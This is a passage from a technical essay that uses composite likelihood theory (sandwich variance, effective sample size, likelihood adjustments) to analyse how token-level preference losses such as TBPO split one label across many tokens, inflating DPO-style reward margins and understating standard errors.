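Bringing this down to 0.847 with β = 0.1 would require the divergence on the preferred response to exceed that on the rejected response by 76, or 7.6 per token. Even if the trained model matched the reference model after the rejected prefixes, it would have to make tokens sampled from the reference model after a typical preferred prefix about 2,000 times less likely, as a geometric average.

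The available measurement suggests the opposite. Zeng and colleagues trained a model with DPO on IMDb film reviews and found that divergence grew faster on the rejected responses. If TBPO-A behaves similarly, its divergences would raise the implicit reward difference above 8.47. But that experiment used a single-term loss, so the evidence comes from a similar setting, not from TBPO itself.

The definition of an advantage offers better protection, at least with ideal data. If tokens are drawn from the reference model, their advantages average zero after every prefix. In the comparison after "Canberra," and "Sydney,", the city has already decided the label. If the data contained every possible next token as often as the reference model would write it, training couldn't raise all the advantages after "Canberra," because their average must stay at zero. Since the loss is convex, its minimum would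 be at a margin of zero for every pair of next tokens, so this redundant step would add nothing to the total.

Real datasets rarely have more than a few continuations of a long prefix, so a model can raise the recorded token's advantage while lowering the advantages of tokens that never appear in the data. The margin can then approach 0.847. The calculation with ten full margins therefore applies to sparse data, and complete coverage would remove the redundant part.

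The way TBPO-A estimates the divergence makes matters stranger. If an implementation evaluates the one-token estimate, r − 1 − log r, on the recorded token itself, the logarithms cancel:

β log r + β(r − 1 − log r) = β(r − 1).

A margin of 0.847 with β = 0.1 then requires the preferred token's ratio to exceed the rejected token's by 8.47. If the rejected token's probability hasn't changed, the preferred token must become 9.47 times as likely, which contributes 0.225 to the implicit reward difference. Ten such steps contribute 2.25, which gives a predicted preference of 90%. This is much less extreme than 99.98%, but only because a one-token estimate has replaced an average. Common tokens also cannot become 9.47 times as likely, since a token that already has a probability of 20% can increase at most fivefold.

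### TBPO-Q and its learned offset

TBPO-Q has a better remedy in theory. If its offset contains the log-odds established before step t, the tokens at step t only need to supply the change, and the changes sum to the correct total.

For the ten prefixes whose win probability rises from 50% to 70%, the token scores add up to 4.13 − 3.28f, where f is the fraction of the earlier log-odds that the offset captures at each step.

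| Fraction captured by the offset | Sum of token scores | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 98.4% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 92.3% |
| 90% | 1.18 | 76.4% |
| 100% | 0.85 | 70.0% |

This calculation treats the offset as the expected reward from a prefix. TBPO-Q's actual offset is β log Z, which is larger than that expected reward by β times the divergence. Even a perfect offset would therefore leave the difference in divergences that TDPO includes in its formula.

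It is unknown whether the small network that predicts log Z gets close to this ideal. To represent a 70% preference with β = 0.1, its outputs for the two prefixes must differ by 8.47. Nguyen and colleagues give it a learning rate of 0.001, compared with 0.0000005 for the language model, so it may well adapt quickly. But the preference loss depends only on the combined margin. For an isolated pair, a margin of 0.847 fits equally well whether it comes from the tokens, the offset or both. Only other pairs with the same prefixes and different continuations can separate the two contributions. The offset might therefore absorb too little, leaving an excessive preference in the language model, or too much, leaving the language model almost nothing to learn.

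To test the offset's practical value, Nguyen and colleagues removed it by fixing the state weight w_t at 1. Without the offset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 68.4 over six benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for TBPO-Q, 70.5 for TBPO-A and 66.2 for DPO. The state weights evidently help on these tasks. However, benchmark scores do not measure the size of the reward margins, so the experiment cannot show which row of the table applies.

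They attribute the near tie between TBPO-Q and TBPO-A to both approximating the same correction. In their formulas, however, a Q-value is an advantage plus the value of the prefix, so the two corrections differ by exactly the evidence that a copied label counts repeatedly. At the tenth prefix in the example, the difference in Q-values should be 0.847, while the difference in advantages should be about 0.10. A label that 70% of people would give cannot be the right target for both, and similar benchmark scores don't show that either state weight works as derived.

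### Labels that nobody contradicts

All the calculations with a 70% preference rely on the 30% of labels that disagree. If all the labels agreed, DPO's margin would have no finite best value either.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response always beats its alternative, the optimal language model gives the losing response a probability of zero, however large the coefficient on the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

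They point out that small samples create the same problem even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one response and three people judge the pair, all three choose that response 51% of the time. With one judgment per pair, every observed win rate is 0 or 1.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, prove the result for a whole dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own parameter. Every DPO margin then tends to infinity for any positive β, which can slow the growth but not change the limit. These assumptions are extreme, but they argue that real training comes fairly close to them because models have billions of parameters and each pair has only one label.

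The margin becomes infinite if the rejected response's probability falls to zero while the preferred response's stays above zero, even if the preferred response remains unlikely. Fisch and colleagues show that the solutions include models that put nearly all their probability on text outside the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that, despite the penalty, a DPO model can fit the rewards accurately on the responses in the data and still be arbitrarily far from its reference model.

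The older two-stage procedure has some accidental protection. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that developers regularise the separate reward model and leave it underfitted, so its rewards stay finite and the later penalty still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. IPO, the alternative Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, replaces the log-odds in the objective with the preference probability, which cannot exceed 1, so an uncontradicted label has a finite target.

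Extreme margins can therefore arise without splitting the label. On uncontradicted labels, splitting changes how fast the margin grows, because each token's gradient shrinks as that token's own margin grows, rather than as the total margin grows, as in DPO.

Plain gradient descent with very small steps can be solved exactly for ten separately adjustable token margins and a single uncontradicted label. When DPO has raised the predicted probability of that label to 90%, the summed split loss has raised it to 98.9% and the averaged split loss to only 62%. When DPO reaches 99%, the averaged loss has reached 98.9%, and it then overtakes DPO. Averaging makes training on the split loss ten times slower but doesn't change the path it follows.

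That delay may be smaller in practice. Nguyen and colleagues train with RMSProp, an optimiser that divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If all pairs had the same length, this division would largely cancel the factor 1/T. With mixed lengths, averaging still gives each token in a long response less influence than a token in a short one.

### Shared parameters and early stopping

A real language model cannot choose each margin separately, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all tokens. If a common word occurs equally often in preferred and rejected responses, training pushes its probability both up and down, and its margin may stay near zero. If only three of the ten steps can fit the label, the total is 2.54 and the prediction is 92.7%. If only one can, the total is correct. The excess therefore depends on the number of steps that can fit the label, which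 is usually smaller than the number of tokens.

Sharing also causes errors unrelated to splitting. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that single-term training on independently drawn comparisons recovers the true win rates when some Bradley-Terry model in the chosen family can represent them. Otherwise, training finds the closest model in that family. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) reports that a DPO model with too few parameters fits a compromise that gives more weight to pairs with more comparisons.

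Even a model with unlimited capacity must sometimes compromise because, as Wills and colleagues note, reward differences must add up to zero around any cycle of three responses. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 84.5% of the time. If A actually beats C only 70% of the time, the best fit to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair predicts 64% for the first two pairs and 76% for A over C, which is overconfident even though every label counts once.

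Stopping early limits the growth of the total margin, but the split loss can't be used to tell when to stop. If 70% of labels favour A, the correct total margin is 0.847. When ten equal token margins add up to that total, each is only 0.085, which corresponds to a 52.1% probability that A is preferred. The average gradient on each margin is then still 89% of its initial size, whereas DPO's average gradient is zero at the same total margin.

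Most training runs probably stop well before the ten margins reach 0.847 each. With β = 0.1, the split loss requires the 4,800-fold change in relative probability at each of the ten steps, whereas DPO requires it only once for the whole pair. Nguyen and colleagues train for a single pass through the data at a low learning rate, so the limiting values are a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

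Choosing a stopping point is hard even for DPO. In a simplified model that ignores word order, Fisch and colleagues find that preferred responses lose probability faster when the two responses are similar, so a stopping point that suits one pair leaves another underfitted. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues warn that validation loss is only a loose guide to the quality of generated text. Their analysis admits only models whose margins stay within a fixed bound, so it does not rely on early stopping to keep margins finite.

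Validation loss can be a good guide to preference strength, as opposed to text quality, if it is computed on the total margin. With ten token margins of 0.847 each, the averaged split loss on new labels is 0.611, the lowest value possible for a 70% preference. The single-term loss on the total margin of 8.47 is 2.54, compared with 0.693 for a model that always predicts 50%. A developer who monitors only the split loss would miss this overconfidence.

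## What composite likelihood theory says about variance and effective sample size

A split loss can overstate both a preference and the amount of evidence for it. Statisticians have studied the second problem for decades, because people who model rainfall, genetics or long-term medical records often multiply likelihood terms from dependent data. They usually do this when the correct likelihood is too hard to compute. The statisticians' results carry over to a copied preference label, but the figures for preference training below are derived from the theory, and the simulations that test the theory concern insurance claims, counts and coin tosses.

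### Multiplying valid pieces

In 1974 Julian Besag proposed fitting spatial models by multiplying the probabilities of each observation given its neighbours. Bruce Lindsay defined a general version in 1988, which Varin, Reid and Firth, in *An Overview of Composite Likelihood Methods*, write as

CL(θ; y) = Π_k L_k(θ; y)^(w_k).

Each L_k is the probability of some part of the data, such as one observation, a pair of observations, or one observation given its neighbours. The weights w_k are non-negative and often all equal to 1. Every factor is supposed to be a correct probability by itself, so the only mistake is multiplying them as though they were independent. Reid (2022), in *Topics in Likelihood Inference*, adds that θ has the same meaning in each factor as in the full model, which distinguishes a composite likelihood from a model that is simply wrong.

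Statisticians already analyse some preference data this way. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models for people who each judge several pairs. In its running example, 303 students in Vienna each made up to 15 comparisons between pairs of six foreign universities. One student's answers are related, since someone who wants to live in London will tend to choose the university there over every other. The exact likelihood of such answers is hard to compute, so Cattelan explores multiplying the joint probabilities of two answers at a time. Those answers are separate judgments, whereas all the terms in a split loss come from a single judgment.

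### Whether a split loss qualifies

Suppose each term σ(d_t) in a split loss is the probability that the label favours response A given only the two prefixes up to token t. Every term is then a correct conditional probability of a real event, the recorded label, and the product of the terms is a composite likelihood. Nguyen and colleagues describe TBPO in similar language, writing that their key idea is to "lift" the label on the whole response to supervision at each generation step.

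In the earlier three-token example, margins of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.347 give the same label three different probabilities, 73%, 38% and 59%. That is possible if each probability is based on a different amount of text. But the win probability after a pair of prefixes must then equal the average of the win probabilities after all possible next tokens, weighted by how often each continuation occurs. A split loss doesn't enforce this, so a model could give A a 60% chance of winning after two prefixes and a 70% chance whichever tokens come next.

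The terms also conflict with the model that DPO fits. In DPO, d₁ is one contribution to the pair's log-odds, but in the split loss it is the whole log-odds at the first token. The same parameters would therefore have two meanings, which violates Reid's condition.

Statisticians have not settled what an estimate means when no joint distribution matches the terms. If the factors are conditional probabilities, the Hammersley-Clifford theorem specifies when a matching joint distribution exists, but Varin and colleagues know of no counterpart for marginal probabilities. Reid (2012), in *Composite Likelihood*, lists a related question as unanswered: "what if different components are estimating different parameters?" In her example, there are several yes-or-no variables and a formula for each pair. If the strength of association differs from pair to pair, the formulas contradict one another by giving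 the same variable different probabilities.

Varin and colleagues note that, under some regularity conditions, the estimate still converges to the parameter value that minimises the weighted sum of the terms' Kullback-Leibler divergences from the truth. For example, if one margin has to serve for all ten prefixes, whose win probability rises evenly from 50% to 70%, the best compromise is the margin that predicts their average, 60%. The estimate therefore approaches 0.405 as labels accumulate. It becomes precise, but it predicts that 60% of people prefer the complete response when 70% do.

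### Sensitivity, variability and the sandwich

The standard error of an estimate depends on the score, which is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter. This score is unrelated to the token scores of a DPO model. For one label with margin m, the score is y − σ(m), where y is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. At the correct margin, the score has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), where p is the probability that A wins. The curvature of the negative log-likelihood is also p(1 − p), so both equal 0.21 for a 70% preference.

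This equality, known as the second Bartlett identity, holds for any correct likelihood under mild conditions. It is the reason ordinary software can compute a standard error from curvature alone. A composite likelihood generally breaks it, so the derivation of the variance has to keep the two quantities apart:

1. Let U_i be the score of all the terms that come from label i, added together. The sensitivity matrix H is the expected curvature of the negative composite log-likelihood for one label, and the variability matrix J is the variance of U_i.

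2. The estimate θ̂ makes the scores of all n labels sum to zero. Close to the true value θ₀, that sum is approximately Σ U_i(θ₀) − nH(θ̂ − θ₀).

3. Setting this expression to zero gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹ times the average of the U_i(θ₀).

4. The average of n independent scores has variance J/n, so θ̂ has variance H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n.

Statisticians call this the sandwich variance because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. Its inverse for a single label, G = HJ⁻¹H, is the Godambe information. When H equals J, the sandwich variance reduces to the usual H⁻¹/n, and the Godambe information reduces to the Fisher information.

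Dependence separates H from J because curvatures add but variances do not. Let u_t be the score of term t, and suppose each term is correct by itself, so that its own curvature equals its own variance. Then H is the sum of the terms' variances, while J is the variance of a sum and also includes every covariance between two different terms:

J = H + Σ_{s≠t} Cov(u_s, u_t).

If the covariances are positive, J exceeds H, and a standard error from curvature alone is too small.

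Factoring the likelihood by the chain rule avoids the problem, because each term is then the probability of one observation given all the earlier ones. Xu, Reid and Xu (2016), in *Note on information bias and efficiency of composite likelihood*, point out that the scores of such terms are uncorrelated and H equals J. This is because each score averages zero whatever the earlier observations were. Ordinary language-model training on text has this form, with one term for each token given the preceding tokens. In that sense, a 200-token text provides 200 pieces of evidence about which words follow which, but a 200-token answer with one preference label still comes with only one judgment.

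### Exact copies

Suppose all T terms are copies of one label and share one parameter. Let h be the information in the label, counted once. Copying multiplies the score by T, so the curvature grows to H = Th. The variance of the score grows to J = T²h, because multiplying a random quantity by T multiplies its variance by T². The Godambe information is therefore

G = (Th) × 1/(T²h) × (Th) = h.

The information is still that of one label. Estimating it from curvature alone would give Th and a standard error that is too small by a factor of √T, as with the coin tosses counted ten times. Multiplying every term by the same weight w replaces H by wH and J by w²J, which leaves G unchanged. Averaging a loss over its terms therefore does not change how informative the data are, but it does change the standard error computed from the curvature.

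*Quasi and pseudo likelihood* (Breheny, 2025) gives a small example that amounts to copying with T = 2. Breheny simulates 200 tosses of a fair coin and fits a model in which each toss depends on its two neighbours, multiplying the conditional probabilities as Besag did. Each neighbouring pair of tosses enters the product twice, once from each side. When the tosses are independent, a short calculation shows that J is twice H for the neighbour effect, so the true standard error is √2 times the naive one. Although the simulated tosses were independent, the fit found a neighbour effect of 0.47 with a naive standard error of 0.207, which is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.023). Using a robust standard error of 0.275 raised the p-value to 0.088.

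### Partly dependent terms

Terms can be related without being copies. If T terms have scores with equal variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then H = Tv and J = Tv{1 + (T − 1)ρ}. Dividing G by v gives the number of independent terms that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ).

Reid derives the same factor for the average of equally correlated measurements and comments that "dependence is a killer". For T = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 10.9, so the effective sample size is about 9 and the true standard error is √10.9, or about 3.3, times the naive one. Increasing T to 1,000 raises the effective sample size only to 9.9, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

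A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors either side of the estimate. If the true standard error is R times the naive one, the interval reaches only 1.96/R true standard errors, so it covers the true value with probability 2Φ(1.96/R) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For T = 100 the results are:

| Correlation between terms | Effective sample size | True standard error ÷ naive one | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
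|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 16% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in data, halves the effective sample size.

A simulation by Breheny provides a check on the coverage formula, although its naive standard errors are too small for a different reason, which is that the counts vary more than the fitted Poisson model allows. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the naive standard error averaged 1.082 and the sandwich standard error 1.713. For that ratio, the formula gives 78% coverage for the naive intervals, and they covered the true value 79% of the time. The sandwich intervals covered it 94% of the time.

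ρ depends on the parameter and need not be 1 when terms reuse a label. If a parameter θ affects the margin at token t through d_t = θx_t, the score of that term is (y − p_t)x_t, where p_t is the term's predicted probability. x_t can vary across terms even though they all share the label y. When every term predicts the same, correct probability, the ratio of J to H is the average of (Σ_t x_t)² divided by the average of Σ_t x_t².

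A parameter that raises all T margins equally has x_t = 1 for every token, and the ratio is T. A parameter that affects only the word "Canberra", which occurs once in the pair, has a ratio of 1, so copying the label to the other tokens adds no false evidence about it. If a parameter raises some margins and lowers others, its effects may largely cancel, and J can be smaller than H. A single ρ therefore cannot describe a language model with billions of parameters. Reid uses 0.1 as an illustration, and it was not measured in preference training. Copying the label should add the most false evidence about parameters that have similar effects across a whole response, such as those that control its tone or level of detail.

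### A thousand labels that look like two hundred thousand

Suppose 1,000 people each compare an answer from one chatbot with an answer from another, and 700 prefer the first chatbot's. The loss compares 200 tokens in every pair and uses a single margin throughout. The estimated margin is again 0.847. Its standard error is 1/√(number of labels × 0.7 × 0.3), which gives

- 1/√210 = 0.069 with 1,000 labels, and
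- 1/√42,000 = 0.005 with 200,000 apparent labels.

The correct 95% interval for the win rate runs from 67% to 73%. The naive interval runs from 69.8% to 70.2%, and intervals computed this way would contain the true value only 11% of the time. The sandwich variance gives the correct interval. For each label, H is 200 × 0.21 = 42 and J is 200² × 0.21 = 8,400, so the variance of the estimated log-odds is 8,400/(42² × 1,000) = 0.00476 and the standard error is 0.069.

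The same mistake affects calculations other than standard errors, which few developers publish for a language model's parameters. An estimate of a reward model's uncertainty based on curvature alone would be too small. The Laplace approximation gives such an estimate, because it replaces the posterior distribution with a normal one of matching curvature. Hypothesis tests would also overstate the evidence for a difference. If 510 of the 1,000 people prefer the first chatbot, a likelihood-ratio test gives no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.53). With each label counted 200 times, the test statistic is 200 times as large and the p-value falls below 10⁻¹⁸.

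Counting each label many times also distorts model selection. Akaike's information criterion, a common rule for choosing between models, keeps an extra parameter if it raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 2. The rule keeps a useless parameter 16% of the time with ordinary data, but 92% of the time if every label counts 200 times. Reid gives a version for composite likelihood that replaces the number of parameters with the trace of JH⁻¹, which here is 200 times the number of parameters.

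J also measures gradient noise during training, because the score is the gradient with its sign reversed. A batch of 32 labels with 200 copied terms each has 6,400 terms, but its gradient is as noisy, relative to the gradient's magnitude, as one from 32 labels with a single term each.

### One parameter for each token

A token-level preference loss usually lets the margin differ from token to token. In the extreme case, each of ten tokens has its own margin. Each margin then appears in only one term per label, so the curvature gives it the correct standard error, which is 0.069 when 700 of 1,000 labels favour A.

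The ten errors are not independent, however. All the margins are estimated from the same 1,000 labels, so the ten estimates are the same number. If by chance 720 people had preferred A instead of 700, every margin would have been 0.944 instead of 0.847. H has 0.21 along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, whereas every entry of J is 0.21. Every entry of the sandwich variance matrix for the ten estimates is therefore 1/210, so the covariances are as large as the variances.

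The implicit reward difference is the sum of the ten margins, so its variance is the sum of all 100 entries in that matrix. This gives a variance of 100/210 and a standard error of 0.69. An analyst who uses only the curvature adds just the ten diagonal entries and gets a variance of 10/210 and a standard error of 0.22. This variance is too small by a factor of T, as it is when all the terms share one parameter.

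The total margin would still be wrong even with a correct standard error. The 95% interval around 8.47 would run from 7.1 to 9.8, and the correct margin of 0.847 lies eleven of these standard errors below the estimate. The sandwich variance measures how much an estimate would vary between datasets, so it does not include the excess in the total margin, which is the same in all of them.

Statisticians who fit separate parameters to overlapping parts of the data can average the resulting estimates. Varin and colleagues describe pairwise fitting, which is used for people measured on many outcomes over time. The analyst fits a separate model to every pair of outcomes, then averages the estimates of each quantity that appears in several models. The sandwich formula gives the variance of that average, including the covariances between the estimates. Averaging the ten token margins would give 0.847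 with a standard error of 0.069, the same as a single-term loss.

### What more labels can and cannot fix

Consistency is the main property that composite likelihood estimates keep when the independence assumption is false, meaning that they still converge to the true value as the data grow. The lecture slides *Composite Likelihood Estimation* explain that this is because the composite score is a weighted sum of valid scores. Each score averages zero at the true parameter value, so their sum does too, however strongly they depend on one another.

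Blier-Wong (2026), in *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models*, proves a version for insurance data that closely resembles the preference problem. An insurance policy can produce several claims, which are dependent because they share that policy. In this analogy, the claims correspond to token terms and the policy to the label. Ignoring the dependence within a policy, he writes, "costs efficiency, not consistency". The standard errors are right only if the analyst sums the scores within each policy before calculating the variance. Calculating it claim by claim leaves out the covariances, and in his simulations the resulting intervals covered the true value too rarely.

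His theorem requires the policies to be independent, the distribution of a claim to be correctly specified, and the data to distinguish between different parameter values. All three conditions matter for preference labels. A hundred labels from one person may also be dependent, in which case the independent unit is the person, not the label. If some terms have the wrong form, the estimate converges only to the compromise value that minimises the divergences.

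Even when all the conditions hold, consistency applies to the parameters of the terms, not to quantities a program later computes from them. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces the standard error of the sum of the ten margins from 0.69 to 0.069, but the sum stays near 8.47.

The growth also has to come from new labels. Reid notes that adding ever more terms to a fixed number of observations requires additional assumptions, such as correlations that fade with distance, so that distant terms act as new evidence. The correlations between copies of the same label do not fade in this way.

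When answers differ in length, a summed split loss can also bias the fitted win rate, because pairs with more token comparisons get more weight. More data of the same kind will not remove this error. For example, suppose half the pairs in a dataset have 50 token comparisons and people prefer A in 60% of those pairs, while the other half have 350 comparisons and people prefer A in 80%. A wins 70% of the labels overall, but a summed split loss with one common margin fits the win rate per token term, which is (50 × 60% + 350 × 80%)/400 = 77.5%.

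Blier-Wong analyses the insurance equivalent, in which policies with more claims also have larger claims. In a simulated portfolio of a million policies, pooling all the claims would overestimate the mean of the underlying claim distribution by about 25%. Averaging the loss within each label, as TBPO does, removes the length bias in this example because it gives every label the same total weight.

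### When extra terms make an estimate worse

Copying labels wastes information when the number of copies varies. If 500 labels have 50 terms each and another 500 have 350, and all the terms share one margin, the long pairs get seven times the weight of the short ones. Even if people's preferences don't depend on length, the estimate is only as precise as one from 640 equally weighted labels, rather than 1,000, since (Σ T_i)²/Σ T_i² = 640. If every label had the same number of terms, copying would neither reduce nor increase precision.

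Varin and colleagues report that the best weights for grouped data vary with the strength of dependence within each group. For products over all pairs of observations in a group, weights that let larger groups count for more are suitable when the observations are nearly independent. When the dependence is very strong, giving every group the same total weight is best. Terms that copy a single label have this very strong dependence.

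Xu and colleagues show that adding even an independent observation can make a composite likelihood estimate worse. In their example, three measurements have the same unknown mean. The first two each have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the third is independent of both and has variance 2. If ρ = −0.8, the errors in the first two mostly cancel, so their average has a variance of 0.10. The composite likelihood does not account for this correlation, so it gives the third measurement a weight of 20%, when the best weight would be about 5%. This raises the variance to 0.144. Adding the third measurement helps only if ρ is above −5/9.

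Terms that cover more of the data are not always better. Xu and colleagues construct three dependent yes-or-no variables for which multiplying the probabilities of pairs gives a less precise estimate than multiplying the probabilities of single variables. Reid reports that for a time series in which each value depends on the one before it, multiplying the probabilities of consecutive pairs uses all the information in the series, but including every possible pair gives a consistent estimate with high variance. She adds that reweighting the terms cannot always recover the lost precision.

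These are deliberately awkward examples, and composite likelihoods lose little precision in many published applications. In a multilevel model for yes-or-no data that Reid describes, the precision loss for the main coefficients was about 20%. Varin and colleagues suspect that such results are too favorable, because researchers are less likely to publish cases where the method works badly. Unlike a split loss, those applications also have a separate observation behind each outcome. When every outcome is a copy of one label, even the best weighting can recover only the information in that label.

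## What sandwich corrections, reweighting and recalibration can repair

When the terms of a composite likelihood are dependent, statisticians usually keep the fit and correct what they compute from it. The same corrections work on a split preference loss, but most of them fix only some of the problems. Splitting a label can make standard errors too small, give the labels too much weight against a prior or penalty, and make the total margin grow with the number of terms. An analyst can correct the standard errors after training without changing the model, but correcting the total margin requires changing the loss or rescaling the predictions.

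The figures for preference labels below are derived. The experiments come from spatial statistics, online retail and model leaderboards, and none involved training a language model on a split loss.

### Adding scores before squaring them

To estimate J for the sandwich variance, the analyst has to add up the scores of all the terms that share a label before squaring the sum.

Suppose three people judge a pair, and two prefer A while one prefers B. The loss gives each label four terms, and all the terms share one margin. The fitted probability of preferring A is 2/3, so each term has a score of 1/3 if its label favours A and −2/3 if it favours B.

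| Label | Score of each term | Sum of the four scores | Square of the sum | Sum of the four squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.778 | 0.444 |
| A | 0.333 | 1.333 | 1.778 | 0.444 |
| B | −0.667 | −2.667 | 7.111 | 1.778 |
| Total | | 0 | 10.667 | 2.667 |

The total curvature is 12 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2.667. Adding before squaring gives a variance of 10.667/2.667² = 1.5 and a standard error of 1.22, the same as for three labels with one term each. Squaring before adding gives 2.667/2.667² = 0.375 and a standard error of 0.61, which is also what the curvature alone gives. (Three labels are far too few for a large-sample formula. They only show the arithmetic.)

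Software can easily make the second calculation. As Stata's *Advantages of the robust variance estimator* explains, the usual robust estimator still requires independent observations. If the user specifies clusters, only the clusters need to be independent. A data file with one row per token and no label identifier would therefore produce a "robust" standard error as wrong as the naive one.

The bootstrap makes the same correction by simulation. The analyst draws labels at random with replacement, takes every term of each label drawn, refits the model, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error. Drawing single terms instead would treat copies of the same label as new evidence. With the three labels above, a third of the resamples would contain only one kind of label and have no finite estimate, so the method needs more than three labels.

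If one prompt produced several pairs, or one person judged many, the analyst should group by prompt or by person, and sometimes by both. Bellio, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) needed both kinds of grouping in *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models*, which uses about five million ratings of clothes by 741,221 customers. Ratings by the same customer are related, and so are ratings of the same item. Their estimate of J sums the scores for each customer and squares the sums, does the same for each item, adds the two results, and subtracts the sum of the individual squared scores, which would otherwise be counted twice. It agreed closely with a bootstrap that resamples customers and items independently.

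The naive variances were too small by factors of 3 to 954, depending on the parameter. For loose-fitting clothes, correcting the variance reduced the ratio of the estimate to its standard error from 36 to 1.8, so the effect was no longer significant at the 5% level. Each rating in these data was a separate judgment, so the ratings were less dependent on one another than copied labels are.

A sandwich variance estimate can be too small even when the terms are grouped correctly. Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, shows that in linear regression the conventional estimator can be biased downwards, in the worst case so badly that its confidence intervals never cover the true value. He recommends the jackknife, which refits the model with one cluster left out at a time and is never biased downwards in his setting. For a split loss, each refit would leave out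 one label with all its terms.

A sandwich correction does not change the estimate. If copied labels have already reduced the prior's influence too much, a correction computed afterwards only measures how variable the distorted estimate is.

### Shrinking the log-likelihood

To restore the balance with a prior, the analyst can multiply the composite log-likelihood by a constant k before combining the two. For one parameter, the right constant follows from matching curvatures. The composite log-likelihood has curvature H per label, but the estimate is only as precise as a log-likelihood with curvature H²/J would suggest. Setting kH = H²/J gives

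k = H/J.

If a label is copied T times and the copies share a margin, then H = Th and J = T²h, where h is the information in one label. This gives k = 1/T.

The correction factor is easy to invert by mistake. Varin and colleagues describe the one-parameter case as dividing the log-likelihood ratio by J⁻¹H. Taken literally, that means dividing by 1/T, which makes the error T times worse. The more general adjustment in the same review divides by an average that reduces to J/H for one parameter, which agrees with the derivation here. In the earlier test with 510 votes out of 1,000, k = 1/200 cancels the effect of the 200 copies.

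TBPO makes the same correction by averaging over steps, which is exact only when the terms are full copies of a shared margin. If the scores of 100 terms had a pairwise correlation of 0.1, k would be 1/10.9, and dividing by 100 would give the data about a ninth of the weight they should have.

The correction also matters for any training loss with a separate penalty, such as weight decay. Counting each label T times has the same effect on the best fit as dividing the penalty's coefficient by T. A developer who tunes that coefficient on held-out labels may cancel the error without noticing.

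### When one constant is not enough

When a model has several parameters, a single constant can be too large for one and too small for another. *Introducing chandwich* (Northrop and Chandler, 2023), a guide to software for these adjustments, uses the highest temperature of each year from 1901 to 1980 in two English towns, Oxford and Worthing. The likelihood treats the towns as independent, but a hot year tends to be hot in both.

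The correction raises the standard error of the average of the two towns' typical maximums from 0.33 to 0.40, because the shared weather makes errors add up. It lowers the standard error of half the difference between the towns from 0.33 to 0.21, because the shared errors cancel. The average needs k = 0.66, and half the difference needs k = 2.38.

Chandler and Bate (2007), in *Inference for clustered data using the independence loglikelihood*, developed an adjustment that handles both. One version stretches the log-likelihood sideways around its peak θ̂ instead of shrinking its height:

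adjusted ℓ(θ) = ℓ(θ̂ + C(θ − θ̂)), with C chosen so that CᵀHC = HJ⁻¹H.

The adjustment leaves the peak in place and makes the curvature there equal to the Godambe information in every direction. For one parameter, C = √(H/J). With 100 full copies, C = 0.1, so the adjusted curve falls as far at a distance of 1 from the peak as the original did at 0.1.

Both adjustments fail when each token has its own margin. With ten tokens and the label copied to all of them, H⁻¹J has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of zero. The usual scalar for several parameters is one over the average eigenvalue, which is 1 here, so it changes nothing. Yet the naive standard error of the total margin is too small by a factor of √10. Choosing k = 1/10 instead would correct the standard error of the total but make that of each token margin √10 times too large. The sideways stretch fails because the ten scores are always equal,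 so J has no inverse.

Stretching the log-likelihood around its peak also requires that peak to be finite, and a pair with one label and its own margin has no finite peak. Multiplying the log-likelihood by 1/T still works in that case, provided a prior keeps the estimate finite.

### Composite posteriors

Multiplying a prior by a composite likelihood gives a composite posterior with the same false precision as the likelihood. Pauli, Racugno and Ventura (2011), in *Bayesian Composite Marginal Likelihoods*, proposed first calibrating the likelihood with a scalar adjustment. Cooley, Davison and Ribatet (2009), in *Bayesian Inference from Composite Likelihoods, with an Application to Spatial Extremes*, independently arrived at the same adjustment and compared it with the sideways stretch, which they call a curvature adjustment.

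The simulations used 500 datasets, each with 50 independent random curves measured at 20 points. The composite likelihood multiplied the probabilities of all pairs of points on a curve, so it used every measurement 19 times. The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that contained the true value in the simulations with the longer-range correlation.

| Parameter | Full likelihood | Composite, unadjusted | Scalar adjustment | Curvature adjustment |
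|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 96 | 16 | 89 | 94 |
| Variance | 94 | 21 | 92 | 93 |
| Range of the correlation | 94 | 37 | 100 | 94 |

Before adjustment the intervals were nearly useless. The scalar corrected most of the error but left the intervals for the mean too narrow and those for the range too wide. When Cooley and colleagues applied a separate scalar to each parameter, coverage became 95%, 92% and 93%. The full likelihood still gave shorter intervals, since an adjustment can correct their coverage but can't restore information that the composite likelihood lost.

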